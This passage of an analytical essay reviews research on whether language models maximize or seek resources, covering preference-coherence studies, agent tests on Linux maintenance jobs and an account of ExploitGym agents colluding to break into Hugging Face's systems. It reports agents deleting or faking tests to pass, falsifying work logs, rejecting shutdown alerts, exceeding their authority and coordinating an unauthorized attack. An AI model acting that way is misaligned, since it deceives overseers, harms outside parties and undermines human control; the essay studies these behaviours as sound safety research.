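Learning a concept is also different from caring about it. A con artist has to know what the victim wants, and uses that knowledge to take their money. Human writing also has plenty about money, conquest and status, so a model that learns from it picks up the concepts for resource-acquiring goals just as easily. Human data may remove much of the handicap that Christiano fears for humane goals, but it doesn't give those goals an advantage over resource-acquiring ones.

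The model's training task might then matter more. Another commenter under Millidge's essay argues that if the easiest goals for a machine to have are those close to its training task, a chatbot will be easy to make friendly and hard to make power-seeking. The commenter expects the reverse for a machine trained on long strategic games.

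## What tests of language models show about maximizing and resource-seeking

If a machine's goals depend on its training task, the effect should be visible in language models. These models first learn to predict text, and developers then train them to answer questions or to act as agents that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Experiments on them provide little evidence about all possible minds, but they are relevant to the likelihood claim because people build these systems.

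### Consistent preferences

An agent that maximizes something needs consistent preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences in 23 language models. They used short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Each model was shown two outcomes at a time and asked to answer only "A" or "B" for the one it preferred. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model picked each outcome.

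They then looked for an average utility μ and a variance σ² for each outcome that would predict these answers:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the bell-curve probability used earlier for Christiano's race. If x and y have average utilities of 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will pick x over y 84% of the time. The preferences are more coherent the better a single set of utilities predicts all the model's answers.

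The formula fitted larger models better. Random answers would produce circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets were circular. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the expected utility of its outcomes, and to valuing a situation by what it was likely to lead to.

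Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. The utilities therefore help predict answers to open questions as well as A-or-B questions, but they leave many choices unexplained.

The A-or-B format probably makes preferences look more complete than they are, because it hides any preferential gaps. Combining results from the two orders can also make a model that always answers "A" look indifferent, since it picks each outcome half the time.

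A model could consistently prefer moderate outcomes, so coherent preferences also needn't be maximizing in the sense that worries people. The questions about quantities, such as numbers of human lives, are more relevant. The models' answers often fitted a logarithmic curve, U(N) = a ln N + b. When a is positive, more is always better, but each doubling of N adds the same amount of utility.

An agent with such a curve would be a cautious maximizer. The earlier choice was between a certain 100 paperclips and a takeover that might yield 10,000. If a failed takeover left the agent with 1 paperclip, it would attempt the takeover only if the chance of success were above 50%, because ln 100 is half of ln 10,000 and ln 1 is 0.

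The results on power were mixed. The models, whatever their size, moderately favoured outcomes that would give an AI power without coercion. Larger models generally disfavoured coercive power, though a few capable ones still favoured it. Larger models were also less willing to accept changes to their own preferences, as one would expect from the Gandhi argument. Mazeika and colleagues don't take this to mean that the models would actively resist such changes.

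Nearly all this evidence consists of models' answers to hypothetical questions. A model might answer consistently because it has learned to write like a consistent person, and it might not act on those answers when given a task.

### Stopping at a target

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested how two small models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, act over a long series of steps. The tests were simple simulations in which the model typed one or two numbers at each step. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps in each simulation.

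In one simulation, each of two models had to keep a level near a target while random changes pushed it up or down. The model earned a point for every unit it consumed, but consuming also raised the level. If the level was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of the gap. Both models mostly succeeded.

The models did worse with two independent levels, each with its own target. They often managed both for a while and then pushed one far beyond its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini added 15 units to the second level, then 20, 25 and 30, and kept increasing the amount, with a few interruptions, until it added 325 in a single step. By then, the level was about 11,000 above its target. That step gained 325 points for consumption and lost about 110,000 for the overshoot.

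The model was not maximizing its total reward. It wasn't a competent consumption maximizer either, because it could have typed a much larger number at the start. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that models may copy patterns in their own past actions or fall back on an assumption that more is better. Copying seems the better explanation for this run, since 15, 20, 25 is an easy sequence to continue.

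In another simulation, the model divided 10 units per step between two totals. Each total had diminishing returns, and letting them grow apart incurred a penalty. Both models tended to favour one total and neglect the other. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave everything to the first total for the last 90 steps, so the totals ended at 1,076 and 154. The last 10 units added about 0.9 points, but would have added 6.3 if given to the neglected total. An explicit hint about balance reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

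When the models had to harvest a resource that grew back, Claude 3.5 Haiku took more than was best in the long run, but GPT-4o mini took too little. It let the stock reach its maximum and kept harvesting 2, 3 and 4 units in rotation. GPT-4o mini, which overshot its target by 11,000, therefore had no general tendency to take too much.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose found these failures by reading the logs and didn't report how often they occurred. Their examples show that giving a model a limited goal doesn't guarantee limited behaviour. A factory that raises its output every day out of habit could use as much steel as one run by a maximizer, though it would probably be much easier to stop.

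### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A competent agent with the wrong goal should go wrong in much the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far models' errors fit this description. They divided error into bias, which is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance, which is how much the results differ from one another:

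error = bias² + variance

They call the share of the error that comes from variance error-incoherence. For example, suppose a machine should deliver 10 boxes each day:

| Boxes delivered | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 every day | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| 10 or 14, equally often | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| 6 or 14, equally often | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |

The first machine behaves as if its goal were to deliver 14 boxes, while the third shows no consistent preference for delivering too many or too few. Armstrong's working test for a goal is whether different starting points lead to similar outcomes. By that test, the first machine is much easier to credit with a goal than the third.

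Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, generally collecting at least 30 answers to each question. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI risk. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula designed for probabilities.

Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. These questions also tended to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Errors were still more incoherent in the longer attempts, although those attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

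On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions they tended to be less coherent, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of various sizes to imitate a procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at reaching it reliably.

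Error-incoherence can rise even when a model becomes more consistent. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 60 and a variance of 40, while a larger one has a bias² of 10 and a variance of 20. The larger model is more accurate and has half the variance, but its error-incoherence is 67%, compared with 40% for the small model.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is some evidence against the paperclip story, but their tasks had clear right answers. They also don't think the training goals for these tasks differed much from what people wanted. They say bias, or consistent error, could dominate if developers trained a very capable model toward a badly specified goal, which is the case people who fear maximizers have in mind.

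An agent with a fixed goal can also make inconsistent errors. A weak chess player loses in a different way every time but always wants to win. Error-incoherence therefore partly measures how well a model works out what to do, and a maximizer with limited computation would make such errors too.

Averaging can also reduce variance. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, so averaging 32 would leave about 3% of it. They point out that an agent usually can't do this with actions in the world, because it can't undo one attempt before making another. But it could compare many plans before acting.

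### Instrumental reasoning during training

Other tests check whether a model's answers show reasoning towards the intermediate goals that instrumental convergence predicts. In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues published InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 such tasks covering shutdown evasion, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, appearing aligned for strategic reasons, and deception.

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave these tasks to 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at successive stages of training. The model's developers had trained it on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. GPT-4o judged the responses.

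| Stage of training | Responses with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% |
| After preferences | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Between the first version and the last, 13 responses stopped showing instrumental reasoning and 3 began to. The paper's abstract and main text give slightly different significance levels for the overall fall in scores, but all are below the usual threshold of 0.05. In a larger model of the same family, with 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, the rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4%. Alparslan and colleagues didn't test the larger model's intermediate stages, so they don't know whether the rate rose before it fell.

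The peak at step 200 is less certain than the fall. A second AI judge agreed with GPT-4o on 55% of the responses at that step. Since GPT-4o answered yes for 46% of them, a judge answering independently of it would have agreed on 46% to 54%. The two judges agreed on 88% of the final model's responses.

Alparslan and colleagues suggest that this kind of training gives a model little reason to gather resources or avoid shutdown, because neither helps it get a sum right. That fits the idea that a machine's goals will be close to its training task. However, the model may only have become less likely to write down reasoning about resources or shutdown. The researchers also cut responses off at 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), which could hide some of this reasoning if later versions think for longer before answering.

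Reinforcement learning can have the opposite effect when the reward has loopholes. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) describes four flawed training games, including one that let the model tamper with its reward. Models often learned to exploit these flaws without being told to. What a model learns to seek seems to depend more on which behaviour is rewarded than on whether its developers use reinforcement learning.

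### Agents in charge of a computer

InstrumentalEval mostly tests what models write, and none of its six categories is about gathering money or computing power. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) gave models control of a Linux computer in a sealed test environment and a series of maintenance jobs. They counted an action as power-seeking if it gained resources, evaded oversight or resisted termination beyond what the job required. For example, a model told to secure a remote login would count as seeking power if it also gave itself permanent access.

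An AI judge flagged 51 cases in 2,800 jobs across seven models, and human reviewers confirmed 40, or 1.4% of all jobs. Corrected rates for individual models ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judge also scored each type of behaviour separately. Resource acquisition averaged 0.87% before correction, while unneeded changes to the computer averaged 2.38%.

To check that the judge could recognize power-seeking, Azarm and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek power in another 40 runs, and the judge flagged every one. Subtler power-seeking would be harder to catch. The reviewers agreed with the judge about every unflagged job they sampled, but they didn't check all 2,749 and assumed the rest were harmless too.

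Some of the cases counted as power-seeking look more like confusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro could see the names of upcoming jobs, and it sometimes started one without being asked, guessing what it involved. It exceeded its authority, but there was no sign that it was seeking more power.

In half of the test conditions, Azarm and colleagues warned the models that they would be terminated if they passed less than 70% of the tests. The threat didn't increase power-seeking overall. The judge flagged 1% of jobs with the threat alone and 2% with no threat, but there were too few runs to conclude much from the difference. Claude Opus 4.6 did respond to the threat by returning to failed jobs to raise its score, and it openly said it did so to avoid termination.

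The low rates also depend on Azarm and colleagues' decision to record one kind of refusal separately. They sometimes sent a model a security alert, with the correct code, telling it to abandon its job. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused to comply in about 40% of runs. Counting these refusals as power-seeking would have made the rate much higher, but both models questioned whether the message was genuine, so they may have been guarding against impostors rather than protecting themselves.

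They also counted cheating on the tests separately. After failing for 15 turns to set up a server, GPT-5.2 deleted the test script. GPT-5 mini couldn't build a database program, so it made a fake one that gave the answers the tests expected. Both models interfered with the measure of success when they couldn't do the job. This is closer to the warehouse AI that adds false entries to its database than to an AI that hoards steel.

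Power-seeking was more common in long jobs. The judge flagged 8.7% of jobs that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confusion may explain part of the difference, but a test of only easy jobs would probably underestimate how often agents exceed their authority when stuck.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a much larger group of agents got stuck while OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to exploit a software weakness and submit hidden data as proof. Some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

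In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR, an AI evaluation organization, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research examined what the agents had done and why. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to join the attack.

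Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. They had quickly found a way to produce the required proof without doing the task, but they thought the automated scorer would also read the record of their work and disqualify them for this. Wijk and colleagues judged that the main motive for the attack was to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI hadn't set up the check that the agents feared, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

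This resembles Bostrom's agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. An agent can do no better than pass an ExploitGym task. The agents already had what they needed to pass, but they doubted that it would count and made a great effort to remove that doubt. An agent can therefore seek access that nobody has given it even without an open-ended goal.

The attack doesn't show what the agents wanted for its own sake, because several different goals could have led to the same actions. An agent whose final goal was a high score would have had a reason to investigate the scorer. So would one that wanted to complete whatever task it had, or one that had learned during training to keep working on any obstacle. An agent that wanted to be useful to the other agents might have joined in because they asked it to.

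Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which might suggest that they cared about the group. But some of these agents believed they were already disqualified, so they may have thought they had little to lose. A more informative test would be to tell such agents that scoring had ended and see which carried on. An agent that wanted to understand the scorer for its own sake would still have a reason to continue, unlike one that wanted only a high score.

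The agents' written reasoning is useful but not conclusive evidence about their motives. Some agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work, and about 7% of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small falsifications. Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and their data lacked a small part of the relevant activity. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), but Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen them and didn't try to confirm them.

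The attack also shows why a low rate of misbehaviour may not be reassuring. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them. But they shared discoveries and gave one another assignments, and together they did things no single agent could have. Azarm and colleagues tested each agent alone, so their rates don't measure how much harm a small share of agents could do by working together.

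### From present models to more capable ones

The work on preferences, targets and errors is evidence about maximizing. It shows that larger models state more consistent preferences and that small models can get stuck in runaway behaviour, but it has not found a model that competently pursues as much as possible of one thing across many situations. The training and system-administration tests and the Hugging Face attack are evidence about resource-seeking, if resources include access and control. The worst behaviour in these cases came from agents trying to pass a test, and there was no sign that they wanted resources for their own sake.

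More capable agents could behave differently even with the same goals. If a takeover had a 0.5% chance of success, the three paperclip-making agents compared earlier would all trade with people instead, and no test of their behaviour in that situation could tell them apart. If the odds were good enough, two of them would attempt a takeover. A model that rarely seeks power today may have no goal that favours doing so, or it may not yet have had a good enough chance of success.

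Greater capability could also remove some of the bad behaviour. A better model might not start jobs nobody assigned to it, or keep adding to a level already far too high. It might also have realized that the ExploitGym scorer didn't check how it got its answer, in which case it would have cheated without attacking anyone.

Developers also change their training methods from one model to the next. Even within a single training run, OLMo-3's rate of instrumental reasoning fell by about three quarters between step 200 and the end, if the judge's scores are right. We can't safely extend a trend in today's models to later ones trained on different tasks and rewards.
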